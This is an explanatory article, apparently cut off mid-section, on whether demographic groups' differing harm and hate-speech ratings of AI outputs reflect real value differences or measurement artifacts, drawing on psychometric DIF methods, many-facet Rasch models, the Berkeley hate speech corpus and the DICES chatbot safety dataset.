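# Group differences in AI harm judgments: real disagreement or measurement artifact?

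## Why two groups can give different harm ratings

A harm rating is a number or category that a person assigns to say how harmful, unsafe or offensive a text, image or request is. Companies that build AI systems collect many of these ratings, and the raters (called "annotators" in much of the technical literature) often disagree. Some of the disagreement is between demographic groups: raters of different races, ages, genders or countries can give different ratings to the same chatbot reply. The groups may hold different values about harm, in which case an AI system trained on one group's ratings will favor that group. But the same gap can appear when the groups understand the question differently, or when they agree about the content but use the rating scale differently. Researchers in psychometrics, the branch of statistics that deals with measuring attitudes and abilities, have studied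 this problem in exams and questionnaires for decades.

Most raters are paid and do the work for a short time. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) contrasts the large, trained, long-serving pools that score school essays with crowdsourcing networks such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and annotation companies that bring in subject specialists for temporary projects. Developers also use their own staff. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), a public collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, in-house trust-and-safety experts rated some of the same conversations as the crowd, and these experts also define the guidelines that raters follow. The crowd raters were paid contractors. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that the organizers recruited them by gender and locale (United States or India) in two phases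 and by gender, race and age in a third. Language models now rate harm as well. When Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label the same replies as safe or unsafe in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the samples.

Developers use human ratings to fine-tune models and to train reward models, which score a model's outputs during later training. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, which sort content into safe and unsafe, learn from human labels, and evaluation benchmarks treat human ratings as the correct answers when scoring a model. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these uses assume that human judgments, properly combined, show what the system ought to do. Combining them usually means averaging or taking a majority vote, so if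 groups differ, the result depends on who was in the pool of raters.

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems reflect a range of human values rather than one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents all reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model can take on a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. The motivation, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), is that training on human feedback mostly targets average preferences and so obscures legitimate differences between groups. Several research teams have since built systems that produce plural outputs, which *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) takes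 as proof that the aim is technically feasible. It is less clear what a distributionally pluralistic model should copy. If 40% of a group calls a reply unsafe, a model that reproduces that percentage matches the group's ratings, but it matches the group's values only if the ratings accurately reflect them.

### Values, readings and response styles

Rating can be split into two steps. The rater first forms an impression of how bad the content is, called the perceived severity, and then turns that impression into one of the available answers. A threshold is the level of perceived severity at which the rater moves from one answer to the next. A rater has one threshold when the only answers are "safe" and "unsafe", and four on a five-point scale.

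Values affect the first step. Two people may understand a reply in the same way and still differ over how much its harm matters. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 AI-written replies to mental health prompts. Their agreement was poor, between 0.09 and 0.30 on a coefficient for which 0.40 is the usual minimum, and it was worst on suicide and self-harm. Average gaps between two psychiatrists reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A steady gap like that could come from one person marking harder than another, but in interviews each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical philosophy. One put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and the third judged with attention to culture. This is good evidence that values affected the scores, though it rests on three people's accounts of themselves, and people often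 explain their judgments afterward with reasons that did not produce them.

Readings also affect the first step, because raters may understand the content or the instructions differently. Oesterling and colleagues used the ratings of 123 people in the DICES collection to fit a small set of rules for each person, predicting which conversations that person calls unsafe. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. The instructions asked raters to judge the chatbot's reply, but some evidently judged the whole exchange and marked a conversation unsafe when the user had said something vile and the chatbot had answered harmlessly. Others marked replies unsafe for changing the subject instead of objecting, a case on which the policy was unclear. The wording of the question can also affect ratings. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, raters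 scored separately how harmful an image was to themselves and how harmful it might be to others. The difference between the two scores was larger for White raters than for non-White raters, so the size of the racial gap in that study depends on which score one reports.

Response styles affect the second step. A response style is a habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever the content. Common ones, according to *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, are choosing the ends of the scale, choosing the midpoint, and agreeing with whatever the question proposes (acquiescence). These habits are fairly stable over time and across topics, but they vary between populations. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European survey data, cites findings of more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England, and more among older and less educated people. *Advancing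 Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reviews similar findings for racial and ethnic groups in the United States and warns that researchers can mistake response styles for real group differences. In harm ratings, a rater inclined to say yes reports more harm when the question is "Is this reply harmful?" and less when it is "Is this reply safe?"

The three overlap. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying an ambiguous rule often means making a moral choice, so a difference in reading may reflect a difference in values. Their own list of sources of disagreement includes misunderstood tasks, ambiguous policies and plural values, but not response styles. A low threshold for saying "unsafe" can also have different causes. A rater may have one out of habit, because the word suggests any risk at all to them, or because they believe on principle that a chatbot should stay well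 within the limits of what is acceptable. Only the habit is a response style.

### One gap and three accounts of it

Suppose many raters from two groups, A and B, each judge the same ten conversations as safe or unsafe. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that group A sees the conversations as equally bad and that raters within each group are alike. Group A calls 30% of the conversations unsafe, and group B calls 40% unsafe.

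Psychometric models express such a gap in logits. The logit of a proportion p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Group A's odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so its logit is −0.85. Group B's odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so its logit is −0.41. The gap is 0.44 logits, which means group B's odds of saying "unsafe" are about 1.56 times group A's. Logits are useful because a difference of ten percentage points is modest in the middle of the range but very large near 0% or 100%.

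The two-step model now takes a simple form. The logit of saying "unsafe" equals perceived severity minus threshold, with the randomness of the logistic curve standing in for mood, attention and everything else that makes a person answer differently on different days. Setting group A's perceived severity at zero, which is only a choice of starting point, gives its raters a threshold of 0.85. Group B's 40% then has at least two explanations:

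| | Perceived severity | Threshold | Logit | Called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Group B, if it sees more harm | 0.44 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 40% |
| Group B, if it says "unsafe" sooner | 0 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 40% |

The two rows for group B match on every conversation and for every possible combination of answers. Ten thousand more raters would make the 40% estimate more precise but would not help separate the explanations, because the ratings depend only on the difference between severity and threshold. Any mixture of the two explanations, such as severity 0.20 higher and a threshold 0.24 lower, fits equally well.

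Group B could also average 40% by matching group A's 30% on seven of the conversations and calling each of the other three unsafe about 63% of the time, since (7 × 30 + 3 × 63.3)/10 is 40. A paper that reported only the two averages would give the same numbers as before. But group B is now 1.39 logits above group A on those three conversations, about four times the odds, and does not differ on the other seven. A general readiness to say "unsafe" cannot produce this pattern on its own, because it would have raised group B's ratings on all ten, so something about those three conversations matters to one group and not to the other.

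### Differential item functioning

Psychometricians have developed tests to distinguish a gap across all items from a gap on particular items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when two groups answer it differently even among people with the same level of the trait being measured. On an arithmetic exam, for example, a question about baseball averages shows DIF if girls score lower on it than boys who are equally good at arithmetic. A lower average score for girls on that question is not enough to establish DIF. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of the methods, distinguishes DIF from "impact", which is a difference between the groups in the trait itself. Impact changes the groups' average scores even when every item works the same way for everyone. Two groups can also have equal averages on a test with many DIF items, if the items that favor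 one group offset those that favor the other. When no item shows DIF, the test has measurement invariance, meaning that once an analyst knows a person's level on the trait, knowing their group adds no information about their answers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) calls invariance a necessary condition for comparing populations. Questionnaire researchers usually test it in stages, each stricter than the last.

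The commonest test uses logistic regression. For one conversation at a time, the analyst fits

logit P(unsafe) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G)

where G is 0 for a rater in group A and 1 for a rater in group B, and S is a matching score, for instance the number of other conversations that the rater called unsafe. The term b₁S allows for the fact that a rater who flags a lot elsewhere will probably flag this one too. If b₂ differs from zero while b₃ does not, the conversation shows uniform DIF: the two groups differ by the same number of logits at every level of S. If b₃ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform and the size of the difference changes with S. With b₂ at 0.5 and b₃ at −0.1, for example, group B raters who flagged nothing else stand half a logit above their counterparts in group A, and the difference has vanished among raters who flagged five others.

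With enough raters, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so analysts also set a minimum size for the difference. *Development of a Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System (PROMIS®) short form* compared older rehabilitation patients with the general population on questions about physical function. It counted an item as showing DIF only if adding the group terms improved the model's fit, measured by McFadden's pseudo-R², by at least 2%. It used a version of the regression for items with several ordered answers, which most harm scales also use.

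### Measuring raters by conversations, or conversations by raters

In an exam, the questions measure a trait of the students. Harm ratings can be analyzed the same way, with the rated items measuring a trait of the raters, or the other way around, with the raters measuring how harmful the items are. Researchers studying the same dataset have to choose between the two.

The analyst can treat the raters as the students. The trait is then a rater's strictness, or readiness to report harm, and each conversation is a question that helps to measure it. A conversation shows DIF if raters in group B flag it more often than equally strict raters in group A. In the example with an even gap, the groups differ only in strictness, with group B stricter by 0.44 logits, and the analyst reports this difference as impact.

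The analyst can instead treat the conversations as the students and the raters as the instrument that measures how bad each conversation is. Many-facet Rasch models take this approach, splitting each rating into the severity of the content, the difficulty of the question, the strictness of the rater and the category thresholds. Strictness is treated as a source of error, so the analyst estimates it for each rater and removes it from the scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did this for 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to summaries of news articles. T5 had the highest raw average among the models compared. After the analysis adjusted for how harshly each rater marked and how much of the scale each used, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. (Severe raters gave lower numbers in that study because they were judging quality, whereas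 severe raters of harm give higher ones.) A group of raters may also be stricter on some kinds of content than on others, beyond its overall strictness. This is called differential rater functioning (DRF), and it is the counterpart of DIF.

So the 0.44 logits are a finding if the aim is to study the raters, but an error to correct if the aim is to measure how harmful the conversations are. We can't tell from the ratings alone which way to treat them. Correcting for strictness is reasonable when there is reason to think strict and lenient raters are looking for the same thing. For the three psychiatrists, this correction would remove part of what the interviews suggest was a disagreement about medicine.

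### What the ratings alone leave open

Some algebra shows where the even gap and the concentrated gap each reach a limit. In the simplest case, a Rasch model, the logit of an answer is the person's position on the trait minus the difficulty of the item. *autopsych*, a software package for such analyses, adds an overall group effect, G, and an adjustment for each combination of group and item, D. If we reverse the signs so that positive numbers mean more harm reported, the even gap has G = 0.44 and D = 0 on all ten conversations. The concentrated gap has G = 0, with D = 0 on seven conversations and D = 1.39 on three.

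With the even gap, a DIF test finds nothing. Every conversation has moved by the same amount, the model books the whole movement under G, and no conversation stands out against the rest. It would be tempting to conclude that the scale works identically in both groups and that the 0.44 logits are therefore a real difference in values. That does not follow. What the test has measured is readiness to say "unsafe", and this readiness is perceived severity minus threshold, the same sum as in the table above. A general response style and a general concern about harm both end up in G. This is the first limit, and better statistics will not lift it as long as the data are the same ratings. (A refinement: if some items separate strict raters from lenient ones more sharply than others, the shifts that vanish into G are those in proportion to each item's sharpness, so a constant shift may leave a faint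 trace of DIF. One would need a lot of confidence in the model to build a case on that trace.)

The concentrated gap looks more informative, and it is, but reading it as "no difference on seven, a large one on three" already assumes something. Add any number c to G and subtract it from every D, and the predicted ratings stay exactly as they were. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, state the general result: when every item might have DIF, nobody can separate the DIF from a difference in the trait without a further assumption. In the model they study, with three or more items and large groups, this sliding of c is the only thing that remains undetermined. Here are three values of c for the concentrated gap, all of which predict 30% on the seven conversations and 63% on the three:

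| Assumption | Group B's overall shift (G) | D on the seven | D on the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven work alike in both groups | 0 | 0 | +1.39 |
| The three work alike in both groups | +1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| The D's add up to zero | +0.42 | −0.42 | +0.98 |

In the middle row, group B is much stricter overall but unusually lenient about seven conversations. That may be far-fetched, but judging it so requires a belief about those conversations that came from outside the data.

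An anchor item is one that the analyst assumes works identically in all groups and uses to put them on one scale. The choice of anchor sets c. If the anchor is neutral, the other estimates are on the right scale. An anchor with DIF still produces estimates, but they are systematically wrong. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, three neutral and two with DIF of 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who anchors on the last item finds no DIF in it, because the model assumes there is none, and finds DIF of −0.8 in each of the three neutral items. The estimated difference between the groups rises by 0.8. Measures of fit can't detect the mistake, because the two versions predict identical data.

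Tests that don't name an anchor still use one. In the logistic regression above, it is the matching score S. Suppose the analyst matches raters on their total over all ten conversations. Among raters with a total of four, those in groups A and B have flagged the same number, so if the group B raters flagged the three conversations more often, they must have flagged the other seven less often. The seven then appear to have DIF in the opposite direction, much as in the last row of the table. Leaving the conversation under study out of the total helps a little, and so does "purification", in which the analyst drops the conversations that appear to have DIF, recomputes the score and repeats. But in each round the analyst judges the conversations by a score that depends on the previous round's choices, so convergence does not show that the remaining conversations are neutral.

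The usual solution is to assume that most items are neutral. Chen and colleagues choose the c that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. In a Rasch model this places zero at the median effect, so it recovers the right answer whenever more than half the items are free of DIF. For the concentrated gap it selects the top row. If group B had differed on six conversations instead of three, the method would have treated those six as neutral and reported DIF on the other four. Chen and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to educational testing, where the test operator looks for a small number of faulty questions to revise or discard. The assumption is harder to defend for harm datasets, because their builders often pick conversations for being provocative, and groups are likely to differ on provocative topics. An obviously harmless exchange would make a more believable anchor,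 but nearly everyone calls it safe, so it contains little information about anyone's threshold.

The three conversations differ from the seven by 1.39 logits more in group B than in group A, whatever the value of c. An analyst can therefore say, without choosing an anchor, that the groups rank the content differently, and can name the conversations involved. For a study of values, this is often the more interesting result.

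The second limit is that it still does not explain the difference. The three conversations might concern a harm that group B cares about more. They might contain a phrase that group B knows as a slur and group A does not, or an offensive user whose words group B's raters thought they were meant to rate. On scales with more than two points, a response style can also produce a difference. Suppose two groups perceive every conversation identically and rate harm on a five-point scale. Group A's four thresholds are at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and group B's are at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, so group B reaches the ends of the scale sooner. Both groups average 3 on content of middling severity. On severe content, at 1.5, group A averages 3.89 and group B 4.16. On mild content, at −1.5, the order reverses, and group A averages 2.11 and group B 1.84. If the severe conversations in the dataset happened to be about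 racism, group B would appear especially sensitive to racism, even though the whole effect came from its tendency to use the ends of the scale.

In exams, DIF usually counts against the item, but in harm ratings it can reflect a real difference in what groups care about. Harm has several sides, so two raters can reach the same total differently, one by flagging insults and the other by flagging dangerous advice. If group B has more raters who flag insults, conversations with insults will show DIF, even though two raters with the same concerns would answer alike whatever their group. Wallin and Huang describe the general mechanism as matching people on an incomplete version of the trait. An exam board would treat the resulting DIF as a nuisance, but someone who wants to know whether groups care about different harms would treat it as the answer.

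Researchers need information beyond the ratings to tell which of these explanations is right. They can review the wording of the items that stand out, or ask raters to explain how they reached an answer. Response times help less, because a quick answer may mean fluency, guessing or boredom. Researchers can also measure the thresholds directly with anchoring vignettes, which are short fixed descriptions that everyone rates alongside the real content. This works only if all groups see the same severity in the vignettes.

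## Hate speech ratings and the group targeted: the Berkeley corpus

Hate speech attacks a particular group, and some of the people who rate it belong to that group. If membership affects their ratings, the gap between two groups of raters should change with the group targeted, like the concentrated gap in the ten-conversation example. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, built by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, is large enough to look for this pattern. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 people in the United States, most of whom also gave their race, gender, religion and politics.

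### Ten questions about each comment

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, considered a yes-or-no label too coarse because it puts a prejudiced remark and a call for genocide in the same class. They instead asked raters ten questions about each comment, nine of which had five possible answers. Those nine covered the comment's sentiment, how respectful it was, and whether it insulted, humiliated or dehumanized the group it was about. They also covered whether it called the group inferior, whether it attacked or defended the group, and whether it called for violence or genocide. The tenth question asked whether the comment was hate speech, and raters could answer yes, no or unclear.

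Hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so the team used predictive models to pick a sample with many hateful and many supportive comments. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each one $7 to rate 26 comments. Twenty of those comments went to about four raters each. With so little overlap, a rater who reported a lot of hate might have a low threshold for calling a comment hateful, or might have received unusually hateful comments. The other six comments therefore came from a reference set of about 70, which the researchers had chosen by hand to cover the range from supportive to genocidal. Each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings, and these link all the raters into one network.

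The public version is smaller. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team dropped raters who worked too fast, who answered too erratically or too uniformly, whose estimated strictness was extreme, or who too rarely named a target on comments known to have one. This left 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments.

### The many-facet Rasch equation

Kennedy and colleagues combined the ten answers with a many-facet Rasch model:

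ln(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater j, answering question i about comment n, picks answer k and not the answer one step below it. Higher answers always mean more hate. The right side has four terms:

- θ is the hatefulness of the comment. A supportive comment by a bisexual person scored −2.99, and a call to deport or kill an ethnic group scored 2.69.
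- δ is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment must be before raters say yes. It runs from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for genocide.
- α is the rater's severity, in the sense of an examiner who is hard to convince. A rater with a high α reports *less* hate, which reverses the everyday sense of being strict about hate speech.
- τ is the extra step from one answer to the next.

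Take a comment that tells an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. Its θ is 1.18. Four of the questions can stand as plain yes-or-no questions, since the team later merged their answers in this way, and τ then drops out. The equation gives these chances of a yes:

| Question | Difficulty (δ) | Easily convinced rater (α = −0.5) | Middling rater (α = 0) | Hard to convince (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
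| Dehumanizing? | 0.61 | 74% | 64% | 52% |
| Hate speech? | 0.86 | 69% | 58% | 46% |
| Calls for violence? | 2.22 | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Calls for genocide? | 3.11 | 19% | 13% | 8% |

Each step to the left multiplies the odds of a yes by 1.65 on every question. On questions with more than two answers, τ sets the spacing between answers. The respect question has a difficulty of −2.26. If the step from "disrespectful" to "strongly disrespectful" had a τ of 1.5 (an invented figure), the middling rater's logit would be 1.18 + 2.26 − 1.5 = 1.94, and the stronger answer would be about seven times as likely as the milder one.

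The model requires each rater to be consistent, but raters do not have to agree with each other. Two people with different α should give different answers to the same comment. Kennedy and colleagues estimated the differences in severity between raters with a reliability of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because one person's ten answers about the same comment are not independent. Kennedy and colleagues left a model that accounts for this to future work.

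### Three tests for a lean

The equation gives each rater a single severity for all comments, so it does not account for differential rater functioning (DRF), in which a rater's severity changes with the content. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) tested for DRF in three ways, focusing on comments targeting Black people and white people, the two races with the most data.

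The first test fits the model twice, once to 19,686 ratings of comments targeting Black people and once to 7,333 ratings of comments targeting white people. The question difficulties stay fixed, so both fits use the same scale. This gives two severities for each of the 4,276 people who rated both kinds of comment. A rater's lean is their severity for white-targeting comments minus their severity for Black-targeting comments, so it is positive if they need less convincing when the target is Black.

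The median lean was 0.35 logits among Black raters and −0.03 among white raters. A typical Black rater's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were therefore 1.42 times as high (e^0.35) when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people. For a typical white rater, the ratio was 0.97.

The test measures the difference between the two medians, which is 0.38 logits, or a ratio of about 1.46. It does not show favoritism among Black raters or impartiality among white ones, because zero is set by convention rather than by the ratings, as in the ten-conversation example. Sachdeva and colleagues define sensitivity relative to the rest of the raters, and more than 80% of the raters in the public corpus identified as white, so the white median was bound to land near zero.

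Each person's lean is a rough estimate. If the 7,333 ratings cover 4,276 people, they rated an average of at most 1.7 white-targeting comments each, so one unusual comment can decide a person's lean. The leans varied widely in both groups, with many Black raters leaning toward white targets and many white raters toward Black ones.

Characteristics other than race also mattered. Liberals leaned further than conservatives toward reporting hate against Black people, as did non-religious raters compared with Christians, women compared with men, and queer raters compared with straight ones. Income and education made no detectable difference. Sachdeva and colleagues state that race had the largest effect. (They reverse the direction of the racial effect in that sentence, but their figures and abstract give it correctly.) The statistical evidence was far stronger for ideology (p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) than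 for race (p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴), but a p-value also depends on the number of people compared, and Black raters were a small minority. Being Black correlated only weakly with being liberal, non-religious, female or queer, so these are probably not all the same effect, though no model included all these characteristics together.

The second test puts the 27,019 ratings into one model and adds a term for each combination of rater and target:

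ln(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ + βⱼₘ

Here m is the group targeted. A positive β means that rater j reports more hate against group m than their overall severity would predict. Each β has its own significance test, so this version can identify individual raters who lean. Most of the p-values were large, and a sizeable share of raters had no lean at all. Among those with a p-value below 0.10, Black raters again reported more hate against Black people than white raters did, and white raters reported more hate against white people. At that cutoff, about one in ten raters with no lean would pass by chance. Each person also rated only a handful of comments, so the test has little power and can miss real leans. The leans from the first two tests correlated at 0.77, which suggests the arithmetic is sound but doesn't replicate the result, since both tests use the same ratings.

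The third test replaces the individual rater with the rater's race, so βⱼₘ becomes μₗₘ, a term for raters of race l and comments targeting race m. With eight racial categories there are 64 such terms, fitted to 55,603 ratings, and eight of them are for people rating comments about their own race. Most of the eight showed in-group sensitivity, meaning raters reported more hate when the comment targeted their own group. The effect was significant for white raters (p = 0.0001), Black raters (p = 0.0007), Middle Eastern raters (p = 0.021) and Asian raters (p = 0.022), but not for Latinx raters, despite plenty of data on them. Most of the terms for people rating comments about other races were small. White raters showed in-group sensitivity here even though their lean had looked negligible in the first test.

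### Why the gap might change with the target

A rating habit that affects every comment equally cannot produce a lean, because it changes both of a rater's severities by the same amount and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This improves on comparing average ratings, where the same habit would look like concern about harm.

A preference for the ends of the scale is harder to rule out. The model assumes that all raters have the same spacing between answers, so such a preference could look like sensitivity to whichever target drew the more hateful comments. Black and white raters lean in opposite directions, but this doesn't settle the matter, because two groups and two targets give only one difference to explain. Results for other targets are better evidence against a response style. When Sachdeva and colleagues repeated the first test with comments about women and men, raters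 differed most clearly by gender and not significantly by race. With comments about liberals and conservatives, they differed most clearly by ideology. A response style could explain all these results only if it varied with a different rater characteristic each time, and always the one the comments were about.

Ratings may also differ because people know the slurs aimed at their own group better than other people do. Kennedy and colleagues foresaw this and underlined less familiar slurs. A rater who moved the mouse over one saw a note that the word might be a slur against a named group. The notes should shrink differences in vocabulary, but they do little to help raters recognize stereotypes and coded phrases that contain no listed word. Insider knowledge can also lower ratings, because some groups have reclaimed slurs for friendly use among themselves. Outsiders may take such a comment for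 hate speech when insiders do not.

Raters may also have had different groups in mind when they answered. Most of the ten items ask about "the group(s) you previously identified", and each rater identified the groups for themselves. If a comment abuses a Black woman, one rater may judge how much it insults Black people and another how much it insults women. Sachdeva and colleagues describe such a comment from the reference set. Black raters found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than white raters did, while Black and white raters agreed about how violent it was. But Black raters also called it hate speech more often. Because the hate speech question does not refer back to the groups identified, differences in which group raters had in mind cannot explain that result, at least for this comment.

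Differences in values remain a good candidate explanation. The best hint is that liberals and conservatives in the corpus differ over comments about Black people. Most of both groups are white, so membership of the target group can hardly explain the difference, and better knowledge of slurs is not an obvious explanation either. But ideology also affects what people take "hate speech" to mean. Some think that abuse of a majority does not count, or counts for less. It is hard to tell whether they read the question differently or hold different values, since the corpus measures neither.

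### Who decided which group a comment targeted

All three tests depend on the raters' own labels for which groups a comment targets. The survey asked whether a comment was "directed at or about" people on the basis of race, religion, gender and so on, and then asked which groups. A comment that mentions or defends a group therefore counts as targeting it. Raters agreed more about the targets than about most of the ten questions. For race, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.67, so raters still disagreed about a fair number of comments.

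Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that identity may also affect these labels. They say only that the sorting relied on the raters' labels, not whether they used each person's own label or the majority's. The two procedures would produce opposite errors. Suppose they used each person's own label. White raters might tick "white" only when they saw an attack on white people, and Black raters whenever white people came up. White raters would then seem more sensitive to comments targeting white people even if both groups saw attacks equally often. Under a majority rule, a comment counts as targeting Black people only if a mostly white pool can tell that it does. Coded insults that mainly Black raters notice would drop out, and the measured lean would be too small.

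The survey could hide a gap between groups of raters, because a rater who named no target group skipped most of the questions. For example, ten Black raters and ten white raters might see the same coded comment. All ten Black raters realize whom it is about, and five find it insulting. Only six of the white raters realize it, and three of those find it insulting. Among raters who answered the question, 50% of each group find the comment insulting. The rule that removed raters who named too few targets could have a similar effect, because it removed some of the raters who were worst at recognizing targets.

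Some of the errors would inflate the published lean and others would shrink it, so we can't say whether it is too large or too small. A sounder test would use only the reference comments, which have hundreds of ratings each, and have the researchers decide in advance which groups each comment targets.

### A second analysis of the same ratings

In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) looked for in-group sensitivity in 135,556 labels by 8,472 raters and found a more mixed pattern. These totals match the public Berkeley corpus, so this is a second analysis of the same people, not a new sample.

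They used only the hate speech question. For each comment about a given group, they paired every rater who belonged to the group with every rater who did not, then counted how often the member rated the comment as more hateful and how often the non-member did. They measured intensity as the first count minus the second, divided by the number of disagreements. If 20 of 100 pairs disagree, and the group member gives the higher rating in 12 of them, the intensity is (12 − 8)/20, or 0.2.

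Of 29 groups, 16 differed significantly from other raters on comments about their own group. Ten of these reported more hate and six reported less. Most intensities lay between −0.25 and 0.25. Giorgi and colleagues conclude that people have a mild but not universal tendency to report more hate against their own group.

This is weaker support for in-group sensitivity than the 2022 results, but the two analyses measure different things. Giorgi and colleagues did not adjust for a rater's overall severity, so their figures combine a general readiness to report hate with any added sensitivity to hate against a particular target. Older raters in their analysis reported more hate against most targets, and the strong result for seniors rating comments about seniors may only reflect that general tendency. Conversely, a group that reports little hate in general could report less than outsiders do in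 comments about itself, even if it is more sensitive to those comments than its overall severity would predict.

Counting pairs also gives the reference comments far more weight. A comment with 600 ratings yields about 180,000 pairs, whereas one with four ratings yields six, so a single reference comment can count for as much as tens of thousands of ordinary ones. The results therefore depend heavily on which 70 or so reference comments the Berkeley team chose.

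### "Sensitivity" or "bias"

Giorgi and colleagues call these differences biases and write of groups that "overestimate" or "underestimate" hate, while granting that nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because they argue that both its statistical and social meanings suggest a true rating from which the rater has strayed, and they think hate speech has no such rating. They instead use "sensitivity", which means only that a person is more likely than other raters to choose a particular label. They concede that this word may suggest people who are too sensitive.

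The Berkeley team also changed its word for α. In the first version of their paper, Kennedy and colleagues described α as an estimate of "survey interpretation bias". The revised version, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), calls it the rater's "perspective". The equation did not change, and the model still takes α out of the comment's score, so anyone who uses that score treats the rater's perspective as something to remove.

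Sachdeva and colleagues also take a position on which sensitivities are good. They recommend training raters from the majority group until they are as sensitive as minority raters, because they think the majority lacks the relevant experience. They reject sensitivities that favor white supremacy. One can defend this position on moral grounds, or argue that people who have suffered a kind of abuse are better judges of it. But the Rasch model doesn't support it, because in the third test white raters' extra sensitivity to comments about white people is the same kind of number as Black raters' extra sensitivity to comments about Black people.

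### Language models as raters

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, put the same questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. All nine reported hate more readily than the median human rater. Their severities on the human scale ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama, which makes Llama's odds of reporting hate about 3.6 times those of a human rater at zero. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to report less hate, which brought them closer to the human median.

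A single severity value describes the models poorly. They were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech" but less likely than expected to rate a comment as dehumanizing a group or calling for violence or genocide. Among the human raters, 65% rated a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language as dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. The human figure is close to the 64% that the equation gives for what appears to be the same comment. Humans and models agreed that another comment, which described violence against disabled people, called for violence, but 75% of the humans and only one of the nine models rated it as calling for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the wording of the most serious questions more literally. If so, humans and models read those questions differently, and an average over the ten questions would have obscured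 this.

They also checked whether the five answers to each question worked as steps. On a working scale, each τ is higher than the one before, because "strongly agree" should take more hatefulness than "agree". For a question with three answers and a comment in the middle of its range, the statistical model predicts that 58% of ratings will fall on the middle answer if the steps are at −1 and 1. If those steps are in the wrong order, it predicts 16%, and raters mostly jump from one end to the other. The AI models' steps on dehumanization, violence and genocide followed no consistent order, yet the models agreed well with one another. Their alpha on the violence question was 0.76, compared with 0.70 for human raters on the same comments. High agreement does not show that all five answers work, because raters who all jump at the same point agree perfectly without using the answers in between.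 Human raters had trouble with these questions too, which is why the Berkeley team merged answer options.

When Sachdeva and Boudol put the genocide question first and the sentiment question last, four of the less capable models set a significantly higher bar for rating a comment hateful, with odds ratios between 1.31 and 1.84. The largest shift is 0.61 logits, more than the 0.38 that separates the median leans of Black and white raters. People may react less to question order, and a general shift in severity is not a lean. But it would be odd to say that reordering the questions changed the models' values, and a shift of this size in a human group could easily be mistaken for a moral difference.

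Finally, the models' ratings changed with the group targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments, each with at least four human raters, at least 75% of whom had named the same target. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target, the model reported significantly more or less hate than its overall severity predicted. All nine models reported more than predicted against Muslims, and most did so for Jewish people. They generally reported less than predicted against gay people. On comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to report less than predicted and the less capable ones more. Since models belong to none of these groups, such differences can arise without group membership. However, the predictions depend on comment scores taken from the human ratings, so the models' lower ratings of hate against gay people may equally reflect higher ratings by the human raters.

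## Chatbot safety ratings by race: the DICES dataset

In the Berkeley corpus, different people rated different comments. For DICES-350, the smaller of the two collections in *DICES Dataset*, a team mostly from Google had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Differences between groups' average ratings therefore can't come from reading different conversations.

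### One "Yes" out of sixteen

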